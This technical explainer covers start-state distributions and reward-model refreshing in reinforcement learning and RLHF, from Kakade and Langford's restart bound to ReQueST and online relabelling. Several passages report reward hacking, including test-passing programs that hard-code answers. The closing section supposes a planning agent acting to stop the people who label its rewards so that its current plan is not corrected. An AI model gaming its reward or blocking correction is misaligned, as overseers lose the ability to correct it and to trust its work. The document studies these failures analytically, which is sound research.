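In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied an agent that can start its episodes from a distribution the designer chooses, which they called a restart distribution, μ. It can differ from the task's own initial-state distribution, which is still used to evaluate the final policy.

Their example is a row of 50 states with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that starts at the left and acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, where n is the number of states. For n = 50 this is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, or a century at a million steps per second. The reward is correct, but the agent never receives it, so it has no evidence about how to change its behaviour.

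If the episodes instead start uniformly over the 50 states, one in 50 begins next to the goal, where a random action succeeds a third of the time, so the agent gets a reward at least once in every 150 episodes on average. Once it has learned to go right from there, it can easily learn to do the same from the state before, and so on back along the row.

Kakade and Langford turn this into a bound on how far a trained policy can fall short of an optimal one:

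shortfall ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max over s of [d*(s)/μ(s)]

Here d*(s) is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it begins from the task's own starting states, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in s. ε is the most that better actions could still gain, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits from μ. Performance is the average discounted reward per step. Training can stop once the average gain is small. But a state where episodes rarely start has little weight in that average, so the policy may still act badly there, which lowers performance substantially if an optimal policy would pass through that state often. With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to predict a real shortfall and is more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on.

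In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call the largest ratio d*(s)/μ(s) the distribution mismatch coefficient. It resembles the coverage ratio, but compares an optimal policy with the training starts instead of the trained policy with the labelled data. For the robot in the room of 400 squares, the shortest route from the door takes 30 moves. Ignoring discounting, the best policy spends 1/30 of its time on each of 30 squares.

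- If training starts are uniform over the room, the coefficient is (1/30)/(1/400), or about 13.
- If they are uniform over the 30 squares of the route, it is 1.
- If every episode starts at the door, it is infinite, because μ is zero on the other 29 squares.

An infinite coefficient does not make learning impossible, since the robot may still wander onto the route. It means that the starts guarantee nothing.

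Agarwal and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient methods cannot avoid this dependence, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids it when each state-action pair has its own parameter. With a restricted class of policies, the coefficient returns, multiplied by the approximation error. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that bounding the coefficient requires a start distribution built with knowledge of an optimal policy, which training is meant to find. A perfect simulator would not remove this circularity. When values are linear in known features, the designer can partly avoid it by choosing starts from the geometry of the features alone, and still get a guarantee.

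Good coverage, measured by a small mismatch coefficient, does not ensure fast learning either. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, constructs tasks in which no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the restart distribution supplies it, yet the number of episodes needed to learn them can grow exponentially with episode length. Almost every observation is new to the agent, so seeing where an action leads teaches it nothing and only the final reward is informative. After a restart partway through, that reward looks the same for every sequence of actions except the fully correct one, as with a combination lock. These are worst cases, and a robot can usually recognise that two states are alike.

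When the reward is learned, the starting states also influence which states people label, and the best starts for learning a policy can leave gaps in those labels. Starting only on the 30 squares of the best route is ideal by the mismatch coefficient, but the reward model may then get no labels from the polished patch by the far wall, where a false reward could later attract the robot. A sensible compromise is to mix in starts that a good policy would avoid, although this slows learning somewhat.

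Even among the states a good policy visits, some are better starting states than others. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tested this in inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is learned from demonstrations. Restarting from states in short demonstrations worked as well as restarting from states in the full set of demonstrations, but restarting from states in long demonstrations failed to solve the task. The paper does not establish why.

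### The available choices

Designers mostly choose among five sources of starting states.

| Source of starts | What it requires | What speaks for it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own starts, with whole episodes labelled | Nothing extra | No one has to pick relevant states | Clear judgements, since episodes are long |
| States that a random policy reaches | Nothing extra | Every state is feasible | States far from the start |
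| States from demonstrations | A capable demonstrator and resets | They lie on a good policy's path | Failures |
| Intermediate states built by design | A simulator and knowledge of the task's stages | Every stage gets practice | Stages the designer did not foresee |
| An automatic generator | Resets and usually a known goal | Difficulty follows the agent's skill | States its method cannot reach |

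In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013) used the task's own starting state and showed the expert whole trajectories. They note that this avoids selecting interesting states but makes errors of judgement more likely. In their experiment, a small wheeled robot had to reach another robot whose lights were on. It moved for 80 time steps, and the expert then touched its front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse. Within five judgements, all five runs had found a policy that reached the target. In one run, though, the expert mistakenly preferred an attempt that had spent much less time at the target. In the robot's estimate, having nothing in sight then ranked above every other state, until the next judgement corrected the error.

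Simulations by Akrour and colleagues suggest that mistakes in comparing attempts are most likely at the beginning, when all the attempts are poor and differ little in quality. This is a problem for a reward model because its first data come from that period. Short clips also make better use of people's time. With them, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had collected earlier on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort. Akrour and colleagues also wanted to move to short, well-chosen pieces of behaviour, and named finding the most relevant starting states as the challenge.

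Every state in random-policy data is feasible, because the agent has actually visited it. These data are a reasonable starting point when a random agent already meets both good and bad outcomes. But in the 50-state row, they would contain almost only states near the left-hand end.

Demonstrations show which states an optimal policy tends to visit, which is the prior knowledge that Kakade and Langford recommend using. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, start episodes from states in a few expert demonstrations and favour those where the agent soon fails. Each start has a weight of (H − L)/H, where H is the maximum episode length and L is the length of the latest episode from that start. If H is 200, a start where the agent survived 20 steps gets a weight of 0.9. One where it survived all 200 gets a small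 minimum weight, so it can still be chosen. Each update also applies to neighbouring states. In a maze whose two halves are joined by a narrow bridge, the method learned faster than competitors that had 15 times as much demonstration data. This result comes from one maze with a known reward, so it is only weak evidence of whether the same starts would produce good labels.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, built intermediate states for a simulated robot arm without any demonstrations. Their method, OmniReset, needs an object to move, a set of goal positions and a workspace. It then generates four kinds of start:

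- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- The object lies on the table with the gripper close to one of 1,000 precomputed grasps.
- The gripper already holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for example a peg partly in its hole, with the gripper next to it.

For the last kind, the program puts the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces. Training draws equally from the four collections, in no set order. The agent learned to finish from near the goal before it learned to do the whole task, much as in the 50-state row. It was also free to find its own route. When inserting a drawer, it learned to flip the drawer over and push it in instead of gripping it.

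Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always began in almost the same place, but performed poorly when it could begin anywhere in an area 300 times as large. The result supports using designed starts for moving rigid objects, where the stages of a task are easy to list. OmniReset still depends on its grasp generator, which can fail on objects with complicated shapes.

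Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) automated the choice further in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their program needs one state in which the task is complete, such as a key in its lock. It takes random actions from there and records the states it passes through as candidate starts. After some training, it keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always, and takes random actions from those to find new ones. The starts spread outwards from the goal as the agent improves, and the program continues to include older starts so that the agent does not forget how to succeed from them. ReQueST, a later method, instead trains a network to generate the starting states.

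A known goal state is a strong advantage, but many uses of reward models lack one. If people can only recognise a well-cleaned table by comparing attempts, it is less clear where to begin the outward search. When a simulator and a list of stages are available, designed starts have the best supporting evidence. Otherwise, demonstrations are the natural next choice, with some random or failed behaviour added to help the reward model. Kakade and Langford also suggest including some of the task's own starts in the agent's training mixture. This barely changes the quality of the final policy, and it lets training improve performance from those starts when large gains are possible there.

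### What makes good starts hard to define

**Image inputs.** Drawing every pixel at random gives noise, never a picture of a table. Yin and colleagues avoided this by specifying starts as positions of objects and joints, which the simulator knows exactly. Only after training did they teach a second policy to imitate the first from camera images, using 80,000 successful simulated runs. The success rates changed a great deal along the way:

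| Task | Exact state, simulator | Camera images, simulator | Camera images, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Drawer insertion | 90% | 84% | 15% |

This approach requires a simulator that can set the underlying state and render it realistically. Someone with only recorded images can replay those scenes but has no simple way to place the agent in a new one.

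A small random change to the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm can move the hand a long way, possibly into a solid object, so Florensa and colleagues add randomness to the actions instead and let the physics determine which states follow. Yin and colleagues found that invalid starts can cause unphysical behaviour that destabilises learning. Their program therefore rejects starts with collisions and runs the simulator for a few steps to let each scene settle. *GOTT* (2026), which trains simulated robot hands to grasp and lift objects, draws each start from a collection of valid pairs of object position and hand position. It then shifts the pair by up to 5 centimetres along each horizontal axis and turns it by a random angle. The grasp stays valid because the hand and the object move together, but the starts include only grasps from the collection.

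**Dangerous or irreversible states.** The bridge in the maze of Mehra and colleagues has lava pits on both sides, and entering one ends the episode. The states beside the pits need the most practice, because only a few actions are safe there. In a simulator, the agent can start beside a pit thousands of times. With a real vehicle at the edge of a drop, every failed attempt could destroy the vehicle. The outward search of Florensa and colleagues also fails when actions can't be undone, as with scrambling an egg, because it assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to the starts and back.

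Using a designed starting state requires a way to reset to it. The wheeled robot of Akrour and colleagues could not return to its start, so the expert put it back by hand after every demonstration. *GOTT* runs 4,096 simulated environments in parallel and resets each one every six seconds of simulated time. This difference explains why nearly all the evidence for designed starts comes from simulators. Language agents are also hard to reset once they act outside a sandbox, because a developer can restore the text of a conversation exactly, but not the state of the world after the agent has sent an email or made a payment.

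**Unknown deployment conditions.** Mehra and colleagues tested their agents on a separate set of starts because an agent that does well from the usual starts may not do well from others. Even a wide set of simulated starts can be a poor guide to real performance. When Yin and colleagues used camera images, the success rate of their drawer policy fell from 84% in the simulator to 15% on the real robot, while that of their peg policy rose from 55% to 85%. The simulator results therefore did not predict which task would work better in reality. Lighting, friction and starting positions can all differ at once, so these figures do not show how much the starts contributed.

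### Prompts and partly finished tasks

Any text is a feasible state for a language model, so unreachable starting states are largely not a problem. It is still hard to find relevant prompts that the language model can learn from and the reward model can score reliably.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a default mix of 40% real user traffic, 30% synthetic prompts for rare topics, 20% prompts of increasing difficulty and 10% adversarial prompts. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb, and the guide does not compare it with other mixes. Using real traffic also requires a system that already has users, and their requests may change when the model becomes more capable.

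*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, reports that training on an unfiltered set of conversational prompts, which did not suit the reward, noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding. The developers also left out prompts that required following complex instructions or acting as an agent, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met all the constraints. Such restrictions reduce the prompt part of the coverage ratio, but the most demanding tasks then need another kind of reward.

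Using more prompts does not necessarily improve results. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a first attempt with 5 million newly collected prompts brought no improvement. The developers found that reward hacking was more frequent and more severe where the reward model's scores were higher. They then selected prompts with low scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects such as mathematics and creative writing, and combined them with the original set. This rule is easy to apply, but a low score can mean either that the model being trained has much to learn from a prompt or that the reward model misjudges good answers to it.

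Counting how often a prompt leads to hacking can also mislead. *SimHack* (2026) predicts which training prompts will spread hacking to other prompts. In one of its programming environments, many of the responses that passed only the visible example tests were honest but incorrect attempts, and far fewer hard-coded the expected answers. One hard-coded program, meant to count the ways to colour a grid, returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Hard-coding was rare at first but eventually dominated training, so a developer who removed prompts according to the most common fault would have removed the wrong ones.

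A partly finished answer can also serve as a starting state. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for problems so hard that a model almost never solves them in 512 attempts. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing, as in the 50-state row. The paper's method, PrefixRL, first samples answers until it has one correct solution per problem, which takes a thousand attempts on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand. It then cuts each solution off at several points and trains the model to continue from each point, as well as to start from the problem alone. PrefixRL treats the partial solution as part of the prompt, so training does not push the model to imitate it.

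Where a solution is cut matters a great deal. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near zero until the opening contained a key step, such as the lemma the proof depends on, and then jumped. Cutting every solution in half would therefore make some problems trivial and leave others too hard. They instead chose cuts from which the original model had a reasonable chance of success, much as Florensa and colleagues kept the starting states from which their robot sometimes succeeded.

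PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy was more than three times as high on the hard training problems when they were given without any opening. Training on the shortened problems alone also improved performance on the full ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that adding the openings does not change which policy is best, as long as the openings come from correct solutions that a single policy of the same kind could produce.

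That condition is easy to check when the answer is a number. With a learned reward model, the only evidence that a solution is correct may be the reward model's own score, so a high-scoring mistake could become the starting point for further training. An opening taken from another model may also be unlike anything people labelled, which would make the score of the finished answer less reliable. The evidence for PrefixRL comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it does not settle how well partly finished starts work when the reward is in doubt.

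## Getting labels on states the first data missed

An agent that improves will reach states that nobody has labelled, no matter how carefully a designer chooses the starting states. People can label these states as the agent reaches them, or label imagined versions before the agent acts.

Labelling states during training needs little extra setup, and the labels cover the states the current policy visits most. But a bad state has to occur once before anyone can label it, so this method suits games, simulators and draft texts, where a failed attempt does almost no harm. Labelling imagined states suits tasks in which a single visit to a bad state can do lasting harm, and tasks in which the agent will later start from different states. It requires a world model that can generate the missing states, and people who can judge them.

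### Labelling as the agent goes

In the ten-cell corridor, the first labels covered cells 0 to 4, and the fitted line gave cell 9 a reward of 1.8 instead of −1. An agent walking towards cell 9 has to cross cell 6, where the reward model predicts 1.2 but a person gives a label of −1. Once the network has fitted the new labels for cells 5 and 6, its predictions fall after cell 5. If it continues the new slope, it predicts −3 for cell 7. That is still wrong, but the agent now turns back to cell 5, the best place to be, after one step on the slippery floor.

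Christiano and colleagues keep collecting labels as the policy changes by running three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it on the predicted rewards. In the second, a program cuts clips from the resulting behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far. To choose the pairs, the program draws ten times as many candidates as it will show and keeps those on which three reward networks disagree most. Disagreement is only a rough guide to which labels would be useful, and in some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

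In the Atari games, labels arrived fastest at the beginning, at a rate roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions. The rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule was a compromise between having a usable reward model early and keeping it current later. The reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones had enough influence on it. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the first 2,500.

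Human raters did not keep to the schedule exactly. Labels that come in a burst all cover the same stage of training. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is one reason why agents trained on human labels often did slightly worse on Atari than agents trained on the same number of labels from a program.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the later labels mattered by gathering all the labels at the start of training in one set of runs. The robots had 700 labels and the Atari agents 5,000, all from a program that knew the true reward. The agents performed poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. This is probably because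 a random player often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so the early clips include many examples of losing points but hardly any of winning them.

Another way to fill the gap is to get the agent to behave in more varied ways before asking for the first label. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that a random policy visits few states and does nothing coherent, so a person comparing clips of it can teach it little. *PEBBLE* (2021) therefore first trains the policy to produce varied behaviour, without any human reward. In the corridor, this would take the agent through all ten cells before anyone labelled one. It could also send a real robot off a ledge, so this stage of training belongs in a simulator.

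### Refreshing the reward model of a language model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which all the preference data exist before training, from online RLHF, in which people add labels as training continues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how much the added labels help. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a labeller picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model trained on the choices. The policy then trained on that reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that uses a critic. The labeller was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for people so that the experimenters could look up the true reward. The reward models being tested had 70 or 160 million parameters.

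The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy's own responses have become. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and then became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at larger divergences. However, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small gap between predicted and true reward remained.

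Pooling the labels from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the newest ones. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons. Dropping old labels, as Christiano and colleagues did, therefore gives up this advantage, and it also discards examples of poor behaviour that would be needed to train a new agent.

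A better reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised an earlier one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Restarting from the original language model in every round was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy has learned.

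Gathering labels during training can also reduce the number needed compared with gathering them in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model as each batch of human-style choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched offline RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion. Their method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose its queries, so the tenfold reduction in labels isn't due only to when they were gathered.

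A comparison on real robots comes closer to isolating the effect of refreshing the reward model. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternates between adapting a reward model to the robot's latest attempts and training the policy. Performance kept improving from round to round. The baseline used a fixed reward model with the same data and the same budget for policy training, which suggests that the adapted rewards made the difference.

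### Refreshing without new labels

New labels are expensive, so several methods try to keep the reward model current without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old ones. A comparison between responses A and B gets the weight

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

where π_old is the model that wrote the responses and π_now is the current policy. If both responses are now twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. If both are half as likely, it counts a quarter as much. The refitted reward model is then most accurate on the kind of response that the policy now writes. With unlimited data, this gives the best fit for the current policy, whereas the unweighted reward model stays fitted to the old one.

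With limited data, a few enormous weights would dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A response that has become 39 billion times more likely, as in the earlier example of 500 tokens, then gets a weight of only about 1.02. One would expect weights so close to 1 to change the reward model very little.

The paper's own comparison supports this suspicion. Ordinary RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, in order to keep it where the reward model is accurate. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measured that distance from the latest policy instead, and they also restarted the critic. They then tested these changes separately on a summarisation task:

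| Training method | Share of summaries preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a restarted critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

In single runs, moving the penalty while keeping the old reward model accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Over three runs on the same task, the full method raised the score from 62.9% to 73.6%, so the overall gain is solid, but reweighting probably contributed the smaller part of it. On chatbot data the gain was only three to four points. Reweighting also cannot add information the labels lack, so no weighting of the labels from cells 0 to 4 would show that the floor is slippery after cell 5.

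*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model to produce its own training data. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The reward model scores them and also predicts the average score for that prompt. The method discards responses that score close to the predicted average, then trains the reward model to score those above it higher and those below it lower. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on one chatbot test, up from 30.2%.

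A falsely high reward is also above average, so if the reward model overrates long answers, this training pushes their scores up further, with no human to correct the error. The better chatbot results suggest that the model's own rankings were right often enough to help in these runs. They do not show that the method corrects the errors a policy exploits, because the method has no source of information about those errors.

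Other methods differ mainly in what they adapt and how often. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses throughout PPO, and reports faster learning under the true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. It proves that this reduces an upper bound on the reward error if the activations carry useful information, but that does not guarantee a smaller error in practice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to score written critiques, and updates that model on one part of the data before using it to score the rest. In *EvoRS* (2026), an AI designer reviews recent responses at regular intervals of policy updates and proposes changes to the scoring rules.

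### When stored rewards and value estimates go stale

Each refresh of the reward model changes the reward the agent is maximising, so whatever it stored under the old reward goes out of date. Many algorithms keep past moves and their rewards in a replay buffer and train the critic on them repeatedly. This reduces the amount of new experience the agent needs, but the old model's reward predictions stay in the buffer.

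Suppose the agent in the corridor has already spent 900 steps in cell 9, each stored with a reward of 1.8, before a person labels the cell −1. The reward model learns the label perfectly, but the stored rewards stay the same. After another 100 steps there, the average stored reward is (900 × 1.8 − 100)/1,000 = 1.52. With γ = 0.99, a critic trained on these rewards estimates the value of staying in cell 9 as 1.52/(1 − 0.99) = 152. Staying in cell 5 is worth 100, so the agent remains in cell 9, where the true value is −100. It would take 360 steps in all with the corrected reward for the average to fall to 1 and the critic's estimates for the two cells to be equal.

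*PEBBLE* removes the problem by relabelling, which means recomputing the reward of every stored move after each update of the reward model. This takes some computation but no new experience or human effort. In the example, all 1,000 stored rewards become −1 at once. The paper reports that relabelling stabilised learning and greatly improved performance. *PRIMT* (2025), a newer method for simulated robots, still relabels the whole store whenever it has a new reward model.

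The method in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fills the replay buffer with poor behaviour before training and gives each of those transitions a reward of zero, which is only approximately right. Performance on a simulated walking task suffered when those zeros stayed in place. Relabelling the transitions let later reward models correct them.

Christiano and colleagues expected the reward to keep changing, so they avoided stale rewards by choosing algorithms that learn from fresh behaviour. They also increased the incentive to explore for one of these algorithms, because the policy might otherwise settle on the best behaviour under an early reward and no longer try alternatives when the reward changed.

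Relabelling corrects the rewards but not the critic. In the corridor, the critic learned from 900 steps with a reward of 1.8, so it values staying in cell 9 at 180. Relabelling changes the reward to −1, but the critic's target is still −1 + 0.99 × 180 = 177.2 because it includes the old estimate. A critic that moves a tenth of the way to its target with each update needs about 340 updates to fall below 100. In *EvoHIL* (2026), a method for training robots with human corrections, the reward model influences behaviour only through stored rewards and the critic, so correcting the rewards cannot change what the robot does until the critic has adjusted to them.

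Ackermann and colleagues replace the critic with a new one each time they refit the reward model. They found that refitting after every 100,000 samples worked better than after 50,000 or 25,000, and suspect that the new critic, which is inaccurate at first, needs the extra time to improve. Wang and colleagues can refit at every step because their policies train without a separate critic, and because they rescore the current responses with the updated reward model before changing the policy.

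### Labelling imagined states before the agent acts

With labelling along the way, someone has to drive into the ditch before the reward model can learn about ditches. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead show people behaviour that has not happened. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The agent follows random policies with nobody labelling. From the recorded paths, the program learns which starting states are likely and which state tends to follow each action. For images, it also learns to compress each picture into a few numbers and to turn such numbers back into a picture.
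2. The program searches for an imagined path that would be useful to label.
3. A person marks each step of that path as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the marks.
4. The program repeats the search with the updated networks until the person is satisfied. An agent that plans ahead then uses the reward model.

Each mark has a fixed reward, which in the navigation task is 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks estimate a 60% chance that a step is good and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

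Ideally, the program would choose the path whose label would most improve the final agent, but computing this is infeasible. ReQueST uses four substitutes and searches for one path with each:

- **Most uncertain:** the networks in the ensemble disagree most, so a label is likely to change the prediction.
- **Highest predicted reward:** if the person disagrees with the prediction, the label removes a reward that the agent would have exploited.
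- **Lowest predicted reward:** the path probably contains unsafe states, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- **Most novel:** the path is as far as possible from everything labelled so far. This helps most early on, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor measure of uncertainty.

A search with complete freedom could produce pictures that mean nothing to a person. ReQueST therefore maximises

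usefulness + λ × log(probability of the path)

where λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose path A has a usefulness of 2 and a log probability of −10, while the stranger path B has 5 and −100. With λ = 0 the program asks about B. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1 and −5, so it asks about A.

### How far the evidence for ReQueST goes

The navigation test takes place on a square with a goal region and, further up and to the right, a trap. In training, the agent always starts at (0,0), the lower left corner. In the test, it starts at (1,1), the upper right corner, and must get around the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that can only label states the agent visits after starting at (0,0). One followed a policy that maximised the current predicted reward, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and the other moved at random.

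Agents trained with either of those methods never reached the goal in the test and ended up in the trap 75% of the time. Their reward models had almost no labels from the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one.

The first queries for high predicted reward show why. The initial demonstrations went up and to the right from the start to the goal, and the reward model predicted even higher reward for going further in the same direction, as in the corridor. ReQueST queried the upper right corner, and the simulated person labelled it neutral, which removed the false reward before any agent acted on it.

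This test strongly favoured ReQueST, however. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion by hand instead of learning them, and set λ to 0. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, although the real agent moves at most 0.01 per step and would need at least 142 steps to cross the square. They call the setup a sanity check in which λ = 0 should work best. It shows the value of labels from across the map, but does not test whether a learned model of the world would have contained the trap. In another comparison, the reward model also learned from labels on random positions across the map, but more slowly.

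Their car racing game is a harder test, since the program had to learn its model of the world from images of random driving. Free search produced incomprehensible paths, so the queries began in real recorded states and strictly followed the learned dynamics. ReQueST still did better than labelling real driving, mainly because it sought out varied states, including ones where the car left the road. But the agent started from the same distribution in training and testing, so this result gives little evidence about states that the recordings missed.

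In a third test, on handwritten digits, the labelled images showed only 5 to 9 and the test images only 0 to 4. The program could generate images of the missing digits because its image generator had trained on all ten. The generator replaces the starting ranges that Wilson and colleagues set by hand, but its training data must cover the states that need labels.

Simulated users gave all the labels using the true reward, whereas real people may misjudge strange pictures. Each result comes from only three random seeds. In the navigation and digit tasks, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse, when the test used the same starting states as training. It is most useful when the starting states will change, when visiting some states is dangerous, or when ordinary behaviour rarely reaches the bad states, as in car racing. The random exploration in the first step can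 also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing the data from that step for many tasks, or replacing it with safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

### Rewards for states that a flawed model invents

A learned model of the world also produces states that could never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) examines what reward those states should have. Its example is a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the centre earns 20. The agent plans by simulating the next screens with a dynamics model, which predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. The patch is too small to include the bullet beneath the target, so the model produces a garbled explosion.

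No real screen looks like this garbled one, so real data cannot determine its reward. A reward function written by someone who knows the rules gives a reward only for the correct explosion, so the garbled one gets 0. If the hit comes five steps after the shot and γ is 0.9, shooting is worth −1. If the garbled explosion got the correct reward of 20, shooting would be worth −1 + 0.9⁵ × 20 = 10.8. The agent therefore does not shoot, even though its reward function is correct on every real screen.

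Talvitie's remedy is to start the game and the dynamics model in the same state, give both the same actions, and pair each imagined screen with the reward that the game really paid at that step. The reward model learns that this particular smudge is worth 20. The theory behind this is short. A value is a discounted sum of rewards, so two values cannot differ by more than the discounted sum of the differences at each step:

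value error ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) × average |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here sₜ is the real state at step t, zₜ is the imagined state, R is the true reward and R̂ is the learned reward. The bound does not require the imagined state to be correct, as long as its reward is. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic and that imagined actions are chosen independently of the state, as in random trial runs.

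In 50 trials with the small patch, planning with the perfect reward function failed, and a reward model trained only on real screens did poorly. Training the reward model on imagined screens brought the agent's performance close to what it achieved with a perfect dynamics model, but only when the dynamics model was also trained on its own imperfect outputs. Without that training, planning failed regardless of the reward function.

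The same idea should work with human labels if a person judges the real outcome and the program attaches that judgement to the imagined state. But the agent has to take the action first, so this cannot warn it about a trap in advance. ReQueST doesn't require a real visit, but the person has to judge the imagined picture and might well label a smudge as neutral. Talvitie's method also ties the reward model to one dynamics model, so the reward model needs new training pairs whenever the dynamics model changes.

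### Can a planning agent get ahead of the labels?

Labelling along the way works only if the agent approaches a falsely rewarded state slowly enough for people to react. An agent that plans might instead compare sequences of actions it has never tried, choose the one with the highest predicted reward, and go straight to a state far outside the data. If that first visit is catastrophic, labelling the state afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

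Suppose the corridor has a lift from cell 4 to cell 9 and the agent has a correct map, so it reaches cell 9 in one move without crossing cell 6. A person marks cell 9 as −1, the reward model changes, and the agent leaves. The agent has taken one bad step, just as it did when walking. If cell 9 is an open shaft instead, the agent gets no second attempt. The objection therefore applies only if the agent jumps and the harm is irreversible, or at least large before the next label arrives. That wait may be long, as in the Atari runs, which had about one comparison for every 10,000 steps.

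Repeated jumps make this worse, because correcting one false reward may leave others in place. In the earlier example of scattered predictions, about a hundred out of 10,000 worthless states would look better than the best labelled state. If each label corrects only one state, a planning agent can visit all hundred in turn, and any of them could be the shaft. If the labels generalise to similar states, far fewer visits are needed to correct the errors.

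The navigation test gives the objection some support. The agents planned up to 500 steps ahead with reward models that overrated the region beyond the goal, and most of them ended in the trap. But nobody added labels during the test, so it doesn't show that online labels would have failed. A label after the first failure might have prevented the later ones.

The best approach is to label plans before the agent carries them out. The planner that could lead the agent to a false reward can first find it for a person to label, as ReQueST does with its queries for high predicted reward. People can correct the highest-scoring plan, search again, and let the agent act only when they approve of the top plan. This protects them only if the search for queries is at least as thorough as the agent's planning, the world model predicts the outcome correctly, and the person recognises the harm. The ReQueST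 experiments did not test these conditions with real people or with an agent that searches more thoroughly than the query program.

The objection is more troubling if the agent can foresee the correction. Correcting the reward model would lower the score of the agent's current plan, so a plan that prevents the correction could score higher under the current reward. To carry out such a plan, the agent needs actions that affect the people or computers doing the labelling, and a planner that can predict those effects. The corridor robot has neither, but an agent with broad access to computers might have both. More frequent labelling would not solve this, because the agent could begin by stopping the labelling.

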